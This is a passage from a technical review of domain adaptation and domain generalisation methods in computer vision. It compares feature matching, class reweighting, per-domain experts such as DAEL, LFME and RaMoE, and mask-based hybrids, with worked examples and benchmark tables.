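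This could be because stronger matching did more and more harm under label shift, but there are other possible explanations. For example, a network can also lose accuracy in a new domain by fitting the source too closely. The plots show the accuracy without adaptation only as a flat line, so they don't show whether accuracy would also have peaked and declined under ordinary training.

Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, varied the class frequencies directly. Their source domain was MNIST, and their target was MNIST with digit classes removed one after another. Since the source contained everything in the target, ordinary training should have been a good baseline. DANN became steadily worse as more digits were removed from the target. A second target, MNIST-M, places digits over random photographs. There, DANN helped while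 the class frequencies were similar, but as they diverged it ended up no better than training on source data alone.

They then kept DANN's encoder fixed and trained a new classifier on its features using target labels. This classifier did almost as well as a model trained entirely on labelled target data, so matching had preserved nearly all the information needed to recognise the digits. The problem was that the classifier fitted to the source did not suit the target, as in the counterexample with opposite labels.

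### Matching within classes and reweighting them

Class-conditional matching avoids the conflict with class frequencies. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, make it the basis of a theory of adaptation. A representation satisfies generalised label shift if, for every class y,

$$P_S(Z\mid Y=y)=P_T(Z\mid Y=y)$$

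Plain label shift requires the raw images in each class to have the same distribution in every domain, which fails when sketched dogs look different from photographed ones. Generalised label shift requires this only of the features, so the images can differ. It is also compatible with perfect prediction, because a representation consisting only of the correct label would satisfy it at any class frequencies, but would violate marginal matching whenever those frequencies differ between domains.

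Under this condition, a classifier has the same error rate within each class in both domains. If it gets 5 per cent of dogs and 10 per cent of fish wrong in the source, it gets the same percentages wrong in the target, so its target error lies between 5 and 10 per cent whatever the mix of dogs and fish. Tachet des Combes and colleagues conclude that the source and target errors add up to at most twice the source error of the worst class.

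Checking the condition requires target labels, which are not available in adaptation, so Tachet des Combes and colleagues match the overall distributions after reweighting the source classes to the target's frequencies, which they estimate from unlabelled target data. Suppose that a classifier labels 90 per cent of dogs and 20 per cent of fish as dogs in the source, and 34 per cent of all pictures as dogs in the target. If q is the share of dogs in the target and the classifier's error rates are the same in both domains, then 0.9q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.34, so q is 20 per cent. If half of the source pictures show dogs, each dog gets a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and each fish a weight of 1.6. They report that reweighted versions of DANN and two other methods did better than the originals, with the largest gains where class frequencies differed most between the domains.

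Reweighting does not help with the counterexample above, because the class frequencies are already equal. Matching within classes would rule out the bad encoder, because inputs with label 1 occupy the upper half of the interval in the source and the lower half in the target. But this requires the target's labels.

For domain generalisation, these replies work well among the source domains. The class frequencies there are known, so a method can match features within each class, or draw batches with equal numbers from each class before matching overall distributions. Neither step uses target data. The target's class frequencies remain unknown, but this does little harm under class-conditional matching if the match extends to the target, which nobody can check in advance. The objection about class frequencies therefore applies mainly to marginal methods such as DANN, MMD and CORAL when researchers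 use them without balancing the classes.

### Losses that the training data do not reveal

Johansson and colleagues also give an example in which the choice of feature determines how well the model does on the target domain, but the training data give no basis for choosing. The version here corrects a few slips in the printed formulas. Inputs are points in a square, with horizontal coordinate x₁ and vertical coordinate x₂ both between −1 and 1. The label is 1 in the upper half and 0 in the lower half. Source inputs are spread evenly over the upper left and lower right quarters, and target inputs over the other two. The encoder may keep only one coordinate.

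| Coordinate kept | Distribution in the two domains | Best rule in the source | Source error | Target error of that rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ (horizontal) | identical | answer 1 if x₁ < 0 | 0% | 100% |
| x₂ (vertical) | identical | answer 1 if x₂ > 0 | 0% | 0% |

The vertical coordinate behaves like the animal's shape and the horizontal one like the background. In the source, every dog is indoors and every fish is in the sea, and in the target it is the reverse. Both encoders match the domains perfectly and make no errors on the source, so the objective cannot distinguish between them. An ideal representation exists, with the same distribution in both domains and a correct rule for both, but Johansson and colleagues stress that no method could find it from these data without further assumptions. Domain generalisation has an advantage here only if the source domains differ in the right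 way. A second source domain with some dogs in the surf would show that the horizontal coordinate is an unreliable guide to the label, but one that only added more indoor dogs would not.

The encoder that keeps x₁ does lose information, because it maps points from the upper and lower halves to the same value. Such an encoder is non-invertible, which means the input cannot be recovered from the output. The harm depends on which inputs share a value in each domain, and in what proportions. Suppose an encoder gives the same features z to some pictures of dogs and some pictures of fish. Dogs make up 90 per cent of the pictures with those features in the source, but only 20 per cent in the target. A classifier that predicts "dog" at z is then wrong 10 per cent of the time in the source and 80 per cent in the target. Each picture has the same label in both domains, so covariate shift holds for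 the images, but it fails for the features.

The source loss includes only the 10 per cent. Johansson and colleagues call the other 70 points excess target information loss. This loss is zero when the encoder is invertible or when the lost information matters equally in both domains. Measuring it requires target labels, so training can lower both the source loss and the divergence while this part of the error grows undetected.

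#### Covering the target instead of matching it

One remedy they propose is to stop demanding equal distributions. For a classifier to work in the target, the source needs to contain enough examples of whatever occurs there, but not in the same proportions. Their bound on the target error has the form

$$R_T\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_S[\,w(z)\,\ell\,]+M\,d_{\text{supp}}+\eta$$

The first term is the source loss, reweighted towards features that are more common in the target. The weight w(z) is the ratio of target density to source density wherever the source density is above a small threshold, and 1 elsewhere. In the second term, d_supp is the target's extra probability in regions where the source has almost none, and M is the largest possible loss. The last term, η, is the excess information loss.

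When the source is MNIST and the target is MNIST without three of its digits, the source covers the whole target, so only the weights need correcting. A method that forces the two distributions to be equal has to spread the target's seven digits over the space of the source's ten. Johansson and colleagues also compare two pairs of domains, and the source fully covers the target only in the first. MMD is larger for the first pair, although it is the easier problem, while their coverage measure is 0 for the first and 0.33 for the second.

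This argument applies only partly to domain generalisation, because w(z) and d_supp both depend on target inputs, which are unavailable there. A method could still compare coverage between source domains and penalise features only where one domain has many examples and another has almost none. It would then tolerate features that occur in every domain at different rates, but it would still discard the sea, which occurs in photographs and never in sketches.

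#### Keeping enough to rebuild the image

The other remedy is to keep the encoder nearly invertible. One adds a decoder that tries to rebuild the image from Z, and trains the encoder to make this possible. Nguyen, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-off Between Reconstruction Loss and Feature Alignment for Domain Generalization*, make the case for this in domain generalisation itself. They prove that the information Z contains about the label in the unseen domain is at least as large as each of two quantities:

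- the label information in a source domain, minus an amount that grows with the mismatch between the two domains;
- the label information in the unseen domain's raw images, minus an amount that grows with the reconstruction error.

If no stable feature predicts the label well, the matching guarantee is weak and the reconstruction guarantee may be better. Nguyen, Lyu and colleagues therefore minimise the label loss, the mismatch and the reconstruction error together.

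They also prove that the last two goals conflict. Requiring a more accurate reconstruction can raise the smallest achievable mismatch but never lower it. This makes sense, because features detailed enough to redraw a picture also show whether it was a sketch or a photograph. The curve of mismatch against reconstruction error is convex, so the first departures from perfect reconstruction reduce the mismatch most.

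The decoder can train only on source images, so reconstruction does not guarantee that useful features survive in the unseen domain. In the earlier counterexample, the encoder that moves the source one unit to the right allows a perfect reconstruction of every source input but can still send target inputs to the places of the opposite class. An adaptation method could detect that −0.2 and 1.8 land on the same point by including unlabelled target inputs in the reconstruction loss, but domain generalisation has no target inputs during training. Reconstruction also preserves the misleading colour in Colored MNIST as faithfully as the shape, so it protects against losing useful features without helping to identify them. Where the features still contain the answer, as in the experiment with missing digits, a decoder does not help because the information it would preserve has not been lost.

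### What can remain when more domains must match

Class-conditional matching also limits accuracy, even when the match is exact and class frequencies cause no trouble. A classifier then has the same error rate within each class in every matched domain, so it can do no better in an easy domain than in the hardest one. Suppose that dogs and fish are equally common, and that shape alone identifies 80 per cent of them in both sketches and photographs, while the background identifies all of them in photographs. A model that uses the background could classify every photograph correctly. A model with exactly matched features can classify at most 80 per cent of the photographs correctly, because no model can do better than that on the sketches.

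Each further domain can only lower this ceiling or leave it where it is. In June 2026, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, stated a version of this in terms of information. For a set K of source domains, they consider the encoder that maximises

$$J_K(\phi)=I(Z;Y)-\beta\sum_{i<j\,\in K} I(Z;D\mid Y,\;D\in\{i,j\})$$

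The first term is the information the features carry about the label. Each term in the sum is the information they carry about which of two domains an example comes from, given its class, and β > 0 sets the weight of these penalties. Adding a domain adds penalties, which are never negative, so it cannot increase J for any encoder or raise the maximum. If the best encoders before and after the addition both match all their domains exactly, every penalty is zero and the maximum is I(Z; Y). The label information in the best matched features then cannot rise when a domain is added.

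The theorem is weaker than it may sound. "Cannot rise" allows the information to stay constant, which happens if the model already relies only on a stable feature such as shape. The proof also requires exact matching, which real training does not reach. Finally, it assumes that I(Z; Y) is the same quantity before and after a domain is added, although the new domain changes the pooled data used to measure it. If the new domain contains clearer pictures, the label information in the pool can rise.

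The theorem concerns information about source labels, not accuracy in the target domain, and losing some of that information can improve target accuracy. On Colored MNIST, colour alone predicts the source labels with 85 per cent accuracy and provides about 0.39 bits of information about them, while the figures for shape alone are 75 per cent and 0.19 bits. Replacing colour with shape halves the label information but raises target accuracy from 10 to 75 per cent.

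Nguyen, Tran and colleagues add an example meant to show that the loss can be harmful. Each of two features is either 1 or −1. In two domains, the first feature equals the label and the second is random. In two other domains, the second equals the label and the first is random. Exact matching within classes across all four domains prevents a model from keeping either feature whole. The model can keep their sum, which determines the label half the time. It has to guess the rest of the time, so its accuracy is 75 per cent. A model that used whichever feature equals the label in each domain would always be right.

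But that model would have to know which pair of domains an input came from, and the two features don't indicate this. If the random values are fair coin tosses, a model without matching also gets 75 per cent on average, so matching lowers accuracy no further in this example than not knowing the domain already does. The dog and fish example is different because anyone can see whether a picture is a photograph, and a model could use that to decide when to rely on the background.

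#### CORAL with 3 to 17 source domains

To test the prediction, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues built Rotated-Colored MNIST. It uses the labels of Colored MNIST, a quarter of which are flipped at random. Domains differ in the digits' rotation, in steps of 45 degrees, and in how often colour disagrees with the label, in steps of 10 percentage points. In the target domain, the digits are upright and colour is unrelated to the label, so only shape helps. Because of the flipped labels, no model can be expected to get much more than 75 per cent right. They increased the number of source domains from 3 to 17 while keeping the total number of training examples the same. The table shows target accuracy in per cent for CORAL, which matches covariances, at five penalty weights.

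| Penalty weight | 3 domains | 7 domains | Peak | 17 domains | Fall from peak (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.84 | 68.45 | 71.96 | 69.38 | 2.58 |
| 10 | 50.79 | 68.80 | 71.64 | 68.77 | 2.87 |
| 100 | 50.79 | 68.85 | 70.10 | 66.46 | 3.64 |
| 250 | 50.79 | 65.65 | 68.75 | 63.67 | 5.08 |
| 500 | 50.79 | 59.95 | 67.69 | 59.78 | 7.91 |

Accuracy rises with the number of domains, peaks at 9 or 11, and then falls. The fall is larger when the matching penalty is stronger, and at 17 domains every increase in the penalty lowers accuracy. This is good evidence that strong matching can reduce accuracy when the sources are very varied.

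The experiment is weaker evidence that the harm grows with the number of domains. The gap between the lightest and heaviest penalties does not grow steadily. It is 8.5 points with 7 domains, 2.8 with 11 and 9.6 with 17. The experiment also has no results for ordinary training, so it is unclear how much of the decline comes from matching and how much from having fewer examples of each domain. The method that Nguyen, Tran and colleagues propose, which matches only some of the domains within each expert, also fell 1.86 points from its peak. CORAL performs marginal matching, whereas the theorem is about exact matching within classes. For every penalty, 17 domains gave much better results than 3, so the benefit of variety was larger than the later loss.

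A second test used class-conditional matching on one split of PACS and varied only the weight of the matching penalty. Target accuracy was 89.2 per cent without the penalty, 91.7 at a weight of 0.01, 84.1 at a weight of 1 and 16.1 at a weight of 10. At the best setting, the mismatch within classes was less than half of what it was without the penalty, but a separate classifier could still identify the source domain from the features 89.5 per cent of the time, down from 93.4. The gain therefore came with only a partial match. At a weight of 10, that classifier was right 34.6 per cent of the time, barely above chance for three source domains. The features then matched almost perfectly, but the model recognised the seven classes little better than if every image had the same features.

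## The case for training one expert per domain

A matched representation can keep only what the source domains have in common, so it keeps less when they differ more. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptive Ensemble Learning*, regard this as an intrinsic flaw of matching. They give the example of aeroplane pictures from five source domains, where the only common feature seems to be the aeroplane's shape. Matching would remove texture because it varies between the domains, although texture could still help a classifier recognise aeroplanes in a sixth domain of sketches.

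One reason to train an expert for each domain is that the target may resemble a particular source domain. *LFME* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model trained on infographics, photographs and quick drawings that has to classify sketches. The expert on quick drawings should classify the sketches best, and a model that ignores everything peculiar to quick drawings loses that advantage. Cues from several domains may also complement each other. A watercolour can have the colours of a photograph and the outlines of a cartoon, so two experts together might recognise what neither would recognise alone.

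Both reasons are guesses about the target. Zhou and colleagues claim only that domain-specific information "could potentially be useful" there.

### How domain adaptive ensemble learning works

DAEL, a method by Zhou and colleagues, uses one encoder for all domains and a separate classifier, called a head, for each source domain. The encoder and the head for domain i together form the expert E_i. On a test image, the model averages the class probabilities of all S experts with equal weights.

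Training minimises the sum of two losses. The first teaches each expert its own domain:

$$L_{\text{expert}}=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_i}\,H\big(y,\,E_i(a(x))\big)$$

H is the cross-entropy, which is small when the expert gives the correct label a high probability. a(x) is a copy of the image, flipped or slightly shifted. This loss trains the photograph head on photographs only, while the shared encoder learns from every domain.

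The second loss trains the experts to work together on unfamiliar pictures. It treats each source domain in turn as if it were the unseen target:

1. Take an image x from domain i and make a lightly altered copy a(x) and a strongly distorted copy A(x), for instance by rotating and shearing it.
2. Let the home expert, E_i, predict the class of the lightly altered copy.
3. Let all the other experts predict the class of the distorted copy, and average their predictions.
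4. Change the other experts and the encoder so that this average moves towards the home expert's prediction.

In symbols, the loss is

$$L_{\text{collab}}=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_i}\Big\|E_i(a(x))-\frac{1}{S-1}\sum_{j\ne i}E_j(A(x))\Big\|^2$$

The home expert's prediction is a fixed target, so this loss sends no gradient back through that expert. The home expert receives the easier copy because its prediction has to be reliable. The distortion in the other experts' copy makes their task more like predicting in a new domain.

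### One training step with three experts

Suppose the source domains are photographs, sketches and paintings, the only classes are "dog" and "fish", and the image is a photograph of a dog. The photograph expert gives "dog" a probability of 0.9. On the distorted copy, the sketch expert gives "dog" 0.7 and the painting expert gives it 0.3, for an average of 0.5. The corresponding probabilities of "fish" are 0.1 and 0.5, so the loss is (0.9 − 0.5)² + (0.1 − 0.5)² = 0.32.

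One could instead train the two experts separately, so that each has to match the home expert. Write p* for the home expert's prediction, p_j for the prediction of another expert, p̄ for the average of the others and m for their number. The gradients with respect to p_j are

$$\text{training the average: }\;\frac{2}{m}(\bar p-p^*)\qquad\qquad\text{training each expert alone: }\;\frac{2}{m}(p_j-p^*)$$

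The table shows the probability of "dog" before and after one step of size 0.25. For simplicity, the step changes the predictions directly, whereas real training changes the parameters that produce them.

| | Before | Gradient, average | After | Gradient, each alone | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketch expert | 0.70 | −0.4 | 0.80 | −0.2 | 0.75 |
| Painting expert | 0.30 | −0.4 | 0.40 | −0.6 | 0.45 |
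| Average of the two | 0.50 | | 0.60 | | 0.60 |

The average improves by the same amount either way. But training the average leaves the gap between the two experts at 0.4, while training each alone narrows it to 0.3. The reason is an identity that holds for any set of predictions:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_j\|p_j-p^*\|^2=\|\bar p-p^*\|^2+\frac{1}{m}\sum_j\|p_j-\bar p\|^2$$

In the example, this gives 0.40 = 0.32 + 0.08. Training each expert alone therefore adds a penalty on disagreement between experts. Training their average instead removes this penalty, so an expert can stay wrong about some pictures as long as the others compensate. Zhou and colleagues describe the advantage as each update combining information from the other experts.

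The second loss also makes the experts less specialised. The sketch head, as part of the average, also learns from photographs and paintings. The home expert's prediction on a training image is usually close to the correct label, and when Zhou and colleagues replaced that prediction with the correct label, accuracy fell by only about 0.2 points on two datasets. DAEL is therefore close to training several heads jointly on distorted images from all domains, with extra training for each head on its own domain.

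### DAEL on PACS and OfficeHome

With a small backbone, ResNet-18, DAEL averaged 83.4 per cent accuracy on PACS and 66.1 per cent on OfficeHome, compared with 79.5 and 64.7 per cent for ordinary training. The table gives the percentage accuracy for each hidden domain.

| Hidden domain | Ordinary training | DAEL |
|---|---|---|
| PACS: photographs | 96.0 | 95.6 |
| PACS: art | 77.0 | 84.6 |
| PACS: cartoons | 75.9 | 74.4 |
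| PACS: sketches | 69.2 | 78.9 |
| OfficeHome: art | 58.9 | 59.4 |
| OfficeHome: clip art | 49.4 | 55.1 |
| OfficeHome: products | 74.3 | 74.0 |
| OfficeHome: photographs | 76.2 | 75.7 |

Nearly all the improvement comes from three of the eight hidden domains. DAEL also outperformed the two matching methods in the comparison, which averaged 77.0 and 79.4 per cent on PACS.

Part of the improvement may come from the distorted images, which the ordinary network did not receive. Zhou and colleagues checked this only on miniDomainNet, a smaller version of DomainNet with four domains. Adding strong distortions to ordinary training raised average accuracy there from 54.8 to 55.1 per cent, so they conclude that distortion is not the main cause. However, accuracy rose by 3.9 points on sketches and fell by 2.7 on photographs. DAEL's results on PACS are similar, with a large gain on sketches and a slight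 loss on photographs.

#### Results with unlabelled target data

DAEL also has a version for domain adaptation, which adds a loss on unlabelled target images. If the most confident expert is at least 95 per cent confident about an image, its prediction becomes a provisional label, and the loss trains the experts' average prediction to match that label. This version reached 96.5 per cent accuracy on a set of five digit collections and 61.7 per cent on miniDomainNet, compared with 93.0 and 55.5 per cent for the best competing methods.

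The tests of collaborative training belong to this easier problem:

| Version of DAEL, with target images | Digits | miniDomainNet |
|---|---|---|
| Several heads, training the average | 96.47 | 61.73 |
| Several heads, training each alone | 93.07 | 60.20 |
| A single head | 95.02 | 60.09 |

On the digits, training the heads one by one was worse than having a single head, and on miniDomainNet it was about as good. The benefit of having several experts therefore depended on training their average. It is unclear how far this applies to domain generalisation, where no target images are available for training. The test that replaced the home expert's predictions with correct labels appears to leave out the target loss. In that test, DAEL's standard version scored 56.4 per cent on miniDomainNet, about 1.2 points more than ordinary training with distorted images.

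### An expert for every camera network

Person re-identification means finding pictures of the same person taken by different cameras. A model turns each picture into a feature vector and ranks stored pictures by how similar their vectors are to the query picture's vector. A domain is a dataset from one camera network, with its own lighting, backgrounds and viewpoints. None of the people in the target domain appear in the training data, so the experts have to supply useful features rather than class predictions.

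*Generalizable Person Re-identification with Relevance-aware Mixture of Experts* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduces RaMoE, a network with a shared backbone and a small branch for each source dataset. One loss trains each branch to tell apart the people in its own dataset. Another, the decorrelation loss, encourages the branches to compute different features from the same picture. It scales the branches' feature vectors to length 1, multiplies them entry by entry and penalises the length of the result. The penalty is 0 if one branch gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1), but 1 if both give (1, 0).

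Like DAEL, RaMoE treats each source dataset in turn as the unseen domain. Training makes the other experts' combined features about as good at separating people as those of that dataset's own expert. At test time, RaMoE concatenates the experts' feature vectors, weighting each according to how similar the target's unlabelled test pictures are to that expert's source dataset.

Dai and colleagues trained on four datasets and tested on four smaller ones. The table shows mean average precision, which is 100 when every picture of the right person ranks above every picture of anyone else.

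| Target | One model on pooled data | Best single expert | All experts, equal weights | RaMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRID | 58.9 | 63.6 | 65.1 | 66.8 |
| GRID | 47.7 | 51.0 | 52.3 | 53.9 |
| VIPeR | 63.8 | 68.5 | 70.6 | 72.2 |
| iLIDS | 89.2 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 92.3 |

Weighting the experts equally gives about three quarters of the gain over the pooled model. The joined vector is four times as long as the pooled model's, which could itself help, but summing the experts' features instead of joining them still gave 52.3 on GRID. RaMoE's training also sampled the source datasets evenly, which may have helped. The decorrelation loss contributed between 0.7 and 1.1 points.

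#### Experts that differ only in their normalisation

An expert can be smaller than a branch and consist of only the statistics used for batch normalisation, which subtracts each feature's average and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose a feature measures brightness, and one domain is a dark camera network where it has an average of 40 and a standard deviation of 10, while another is a bright camera network where these are 120 and 20. A picture with the value 50 becomes (50 − 40)/10 = 1 with the first domain's statistics and (50 − 120)/20 = −3.5 with the second's. Two experts can therefore compute different features from the same picture even if they share every other parameter.

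Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Mimic Embedding via Adaptive Aggregation*, use this in a model called META. They object that earlier mixtures of experts grow with the number of source domains, so META's experts share everything except their batch-normalisation layers. The statistics in these layers also help set each expert's weight for a new picture. META also has a global branch for learning features common to all domains, which they think most earlier mixtures neglected.

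*Adaptive Domain-Specific Normalization for Generalizable Person Re-Identification* (2021) reports that an ensemble with separate normalisation layers for each domain improved on a single baseline model by 7.0 points of mean average precision. Simulating unseen domains during training added another 2.3 points.

### Training one model to imitate the experts

LFME (learning from multiple experts), the method of Chen and colleagues, trains a full network as an expert on each source domain and, alongside them, another network on the data from all domains. It uses only this last network at test time.

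This network, which Chen and colleagues call the target model, learns the correct labels in the usual way. It also learns from the expert on whichever domain an image came from. Let z be the model's logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities, and q the probabilities given by the expert. The total loss is

$$H(y,\text{softmax}(z))+\frac{\alpha}{2}\|z-q\|^2$$

The second term is unusual because it compares raw scores with probabilities. Suppose the expert gives "dog" 0.9 and "fish" 0.1, and the target model's scores are 3 and −3, which amount to 99.8 per cent confidence in "dog". The squared distance is 2.1² + 3.1² ≈ 14.0. Moving the scores towards 0.9 and 0.1 reduces this distance, but scores of exactly 0.9 and 0.1 would amount to only 69 per cent confidence in "dog".

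Chen and colleagues think this helps in two ways. Ordinary training keeps raising the score of the correct class, which encourages the network to rely on a few dominant features. Moderate scores encourage it to learn others too. The term also gives more weight to images that the expert classifies with low confidence. These images often lie on the border between two domains, and Chen and colleagues suggest they help the model learn features less tied to one domain.

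The usual case for experts is that they preserve local cues, whereas in that second explanation they are useful because they expose difficult images. The experiments also show that the modified loss alone, without experts, provided more than half of LFME's gain over ordinary training on both PACS and TerraIncognita. On PACS, ordinary training averaged 79.8 per cent and LFME 82.4, while using the correct label instead of the expert's probabilities in the extra term gave 81.4. On TerraIncognita the corresponding figures were 38.8, 46.3 and 42.9, so the experts still contributed 3.4 points there.

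Across five datasets, LFME averaged 60.8 per cent accuracy with ResNet-18, compared with 58.1 for ordinary training and 59.4 for CORAL. With the larger ResNet-50, LFME averaged 64.6, ordinary training 62.8 and CORAL 63.9.

### Adapters and prompts for a pretrained model

With a large pretrained model, an expert can be stored as a small addition to an otherwise unchanged network, such as a low-rank adapter. If a layer multiplies its input by a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix W, changing W freely means learning a million numbers. An adapter keeps W fixed and adds a product BA. If B is 1,000 × 8 and A is 8 × 1,000, for example, the adapter has only 16,000 numbers to learn.

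SemLA is a system of this kind that labels every pixel in a scene. It stores an adapter for each source dataset and the average of that dataset's image features from CLIP, a model pretrained on pictures and captions. For each test image, SemLA finds the adapters whose averages are closest to the image's CLIP features, merges them in proportion to their closeness and attaches the result to the pretrained model. SemLA can support another domain by adding one adapter, without retraining the existing ones. *When to Adapt* (2026) extends SemLA for use on robots, adding a method for detecting when the surroundings have changed.

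An expert can also be a prompt, a pattern of pixel values added to the image. *A2XP* (Yu and Hwang, 2023) learns one prompt for each source domain while keeping a CLIP-pretrained network fixed. It then trains a small second network that gives each prompt a weight between −1 and 1 for each image, and adds the weighted mixture to the image before classifying it. Because the pretrained network stays fixed, it can be adapted this way even if its owner does not want outsiders to modify it.

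A2XP averaged 95.1 per cent on PACS, compared with 90.3 for the best method in Yu and Hwang's comparison. A2XP's average is also far above those of DAEL and LFME, but those methods used backbones pretrained on ImageNet, so the difference does not show that prompts make better experts than heads or whole networks.

### Less data for each expert

If sketches are the hidden domain in PACS, ordinary training pools 6,062 images from the other domains, while a separate photograph expert has 1,670. The expert has to benefit enough from specialising to make up for losing almost three quarters of the data. The survey *Domain Generalization for Person Re-identification* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a trade-off in which pooling uses the data most efficiently, while separate training models the differences between domains better. Most of the methods it covers pool the data.

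The evidence conflicts on whether an expert is better even in its own domain. Chen and colleagues found that experts did better than ordinary training on new images from the source domains of PACS and TerraIncognita. Dai and colleagues found the opposite in person re-identification. Models trained on a single dataset, each tested on its own dataset, scored 81.8, 71.6, 62.0 and 46.6, while a model trained on all four scored 82.6, 74.4, 64.3 and 48.0. The difference may be that the PACS tasks are easy for a pretrained backbone, which already gets about 96 per cent right on the source domains and gains little from more data. Distinguishing thousands of similar-looking people probably requires more examples.

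In a new domain, fully separate experts did badly. Chen and colleagues tried four ways of combining them on PACS, where ordinary training averaged 79.8 per cent:

| Combination of separate experts | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average the experts' predictions | 76.9 |
| Average the experts' parameters | 76.5 |
| Use the most confident expert | 76.0 |
| Weight the experts with a network that predicts the domain | 73.5 |

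Chen and colleagues describe averaging the predictions as similar to DAEL. However, their experts are whole networks that each train on one domain, while DAEL's experts share an encoder and train on one another's images. This difference probably explains why averaging lowered accuracy in one study and raised it in the other. DAEL, RaMoE and META all share most of the network between experts, which is the main reply to the data objection. But a shared encoder has to serve every head, and the experts can differ only in what the remaining layers do with its features.

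### The cost of more domains

Separate networks also require more computation at prediction time. With one domain of DomainNet held out, there are five experts, and every test image has to pass through all of them unless the system selects a few. DAEL avoids most of this extra computation by duplicating only the heads, and META by duplicating only the normalisation layers. Adapters and prompts take little storage, but choosing or mixing them requires extra computation for each image.

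At test time, LFME needs the same computation as a model trained the ordinary way. During training, each image passes through the target model and one expert, however many domains there are, so Chen and colleagues estimate that LFME takes about twice the computation of ordinary training. In their measurements on PACS, a training run took 38 minutes, compared with 24 for ordinary training. All the experts still have to fit in memory during training.

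Chen and colleagues tested whether experts help simply by making the model larger. They gave the ordinary model as many copies of the backbone as LFME uses in training, and its average accuracy on PACS stayed at 79.8 per cent.

All these designs require a record of which domain each training image came from. Chen and colleagues point out that images collected from the internet often lack this information, and that LFME cannot work with a single source domain.

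### Misleading cues within a single domain

The most serious objection is that an expert may rely on spurious features. If every fish in the photographs is in the sea, training an expert only on photographs does nothing to discourage it from using the sea to identify fish. Data from a second domain could show that this cue is unreliable, but a separate expert isn't trained on that data.

On Colored MNIST, both experts would learn to rely on colour, and their average would fail on the target domain. Ordinary training on the pooled data does just as badly, so this dataset gives no reason to prefer pooling.

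Now suppose instead that colour matches the label in 90 per cent of cases in one source domain and 10 per cent in the other. If the domains are equally large, the pooled data show no link between colour and label, and ordinary training should produce a model that uses shape. Each expert still relies on its own domain's colour rule, but if the experts' probabilities are accurate, averaging them cancels the effect of colour. When a digit's colour and shape both indicate the first class, the first expert gives that class a probability of 0.96 and the second gives it 0.25, which average to 0.61. When the colour indicates the first class and the shape the second, the experts give the first class 0.75 and 0.04, which average to 0.39. The averaged prediction always follows the shape and is right 75 per cent of the time, whereas either expert alone would classify by colour.

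Combining experts can cancel out a misleading cue if its relationship to the label differs across the source domains, but not if it is the same in all of them. Real experts may be overconfident, which makes the cancellation less exact.

When Zhou and colleagues trained DAEL on miniDomainNet with the expert loss alone, the individual experts had low and widely differing accuracy, and they call these experts "biased (overfitting)". Adding the collaborative loss improved every expert and made their accuracies more similar. This loss trains the photograph expert to help classify sketches, which have no sea, so learning the shape of a fish reduces the loss. It doesn't discourage the expert from using the sea on photographs, where doing so still reduces the expert loss. The danger is greatest when the target looks like one of the sources. A picture of a dog in the surf resembles the source photographs,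 so a system that favours the most similar expert would give the most weight to the one that relies on the sea.

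## The case for matching some features and keeping others

Hybrid methods share or match one part of the network across domains and let another part differ. Such a network could use the animal's shape everywhere and the background where it helps, if training puts each feature in the right part. Researchers have made this division between individual neurons, between two branches of a network, and between groups of domains.

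### A mask for each domain

Chattopadhyay, Balaji and Hoffman (2020), in *Learning to Balance Specificity and Invariance for In and Out of Domain*, give each source domain a mask that switches some of the network's neurons off. Their method, DMG, uses masks only in the last few layers, and all domains share the earlier ones. A mask consists of one probability per neuron. For each training image, the method does the following:

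1. Look up the probabilities that belong to the image's domain.
2. Switch each neuron on with its probability, and off otherwise.
3. Predict the class with the neurons that are on, and compute the label loss.
4. Update both the network and the probabilities to reduce the loss.

A switch that is either on or off has no useful gradient with respect to its probability. The method therefore uses the gradient for the switch as an estimate of the gradient for the probability.

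With the label loss alone, every domain could end up with the same mask, so a second loss penalises overlap. For two domains whose masks have probabilities p_k and q_k, the overlap is

$$\frac{\sum_k p_k q_k}{\sum_k (p_k+q_k-p_k q_k)}$$

The overlap between two domains' masks is the expected number of neurons that are on in both, divided by the expected number that are on in at least one. Suppose the first of three neurons responds to shape, the second to backgrounds and the third to pencil strokes. If the probabilities that these neurons are on are (0.9, 0.9, 0.1) in the photographs' mask and (0.9, 0.1, 0.9) in the sketches' mask, the overlap is 0.99/2.81 = 0.35. If both domains had the photographs' mask, the overlap would be 0.75.

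At test time, the network makes one prediction with each domain's mask and averages the predictions equally. It multiplies each neuron's output by the mask's probability of keeping that neuron, instead of switching the neuron on or off at random.

A neuron that several masks share can have different distributions of values in those domains. For example, every mask could include a neuron that responds to the sea. DMG therefore shares features without aligning them, and Bui and colleagues object that nothing guarantees a clean separation between stable and domain-specific features.

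#### Accuracy with masks

The table shows average accuracy on the hidden domain, in per cent. Adam and SGD are common procedures for updating a network's parameters, and DMG used Adam throughout.

| Backbone | DomainNet: ordinary, Adam | DomainNet: ordinary, SGD | DomainNet: DMG | PACS: ordinary | PACS: DMG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 28.6 | 28.0 | 31.2 | 68.4 | 73.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 37.7 | 38.3 | 39.0 | 77.4 | 81.5 |
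| ResNet-50 | 40.5 | 44.0 | 43.6 | 78.4 | 83.4 |

On DomainNet, DMG's lead over the better version of ordinary training shrinks from 2.6 points to less than one as the backbone improves, and with ResNet-50 DMG is slightly behind. Its gains on PACS are larger, but the ordinary ResNet-50 model it is compared with there scores about seven points below the 85.7 per cent that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reached with ordinary training. DMG's 83.4 per cent is also below that figure.

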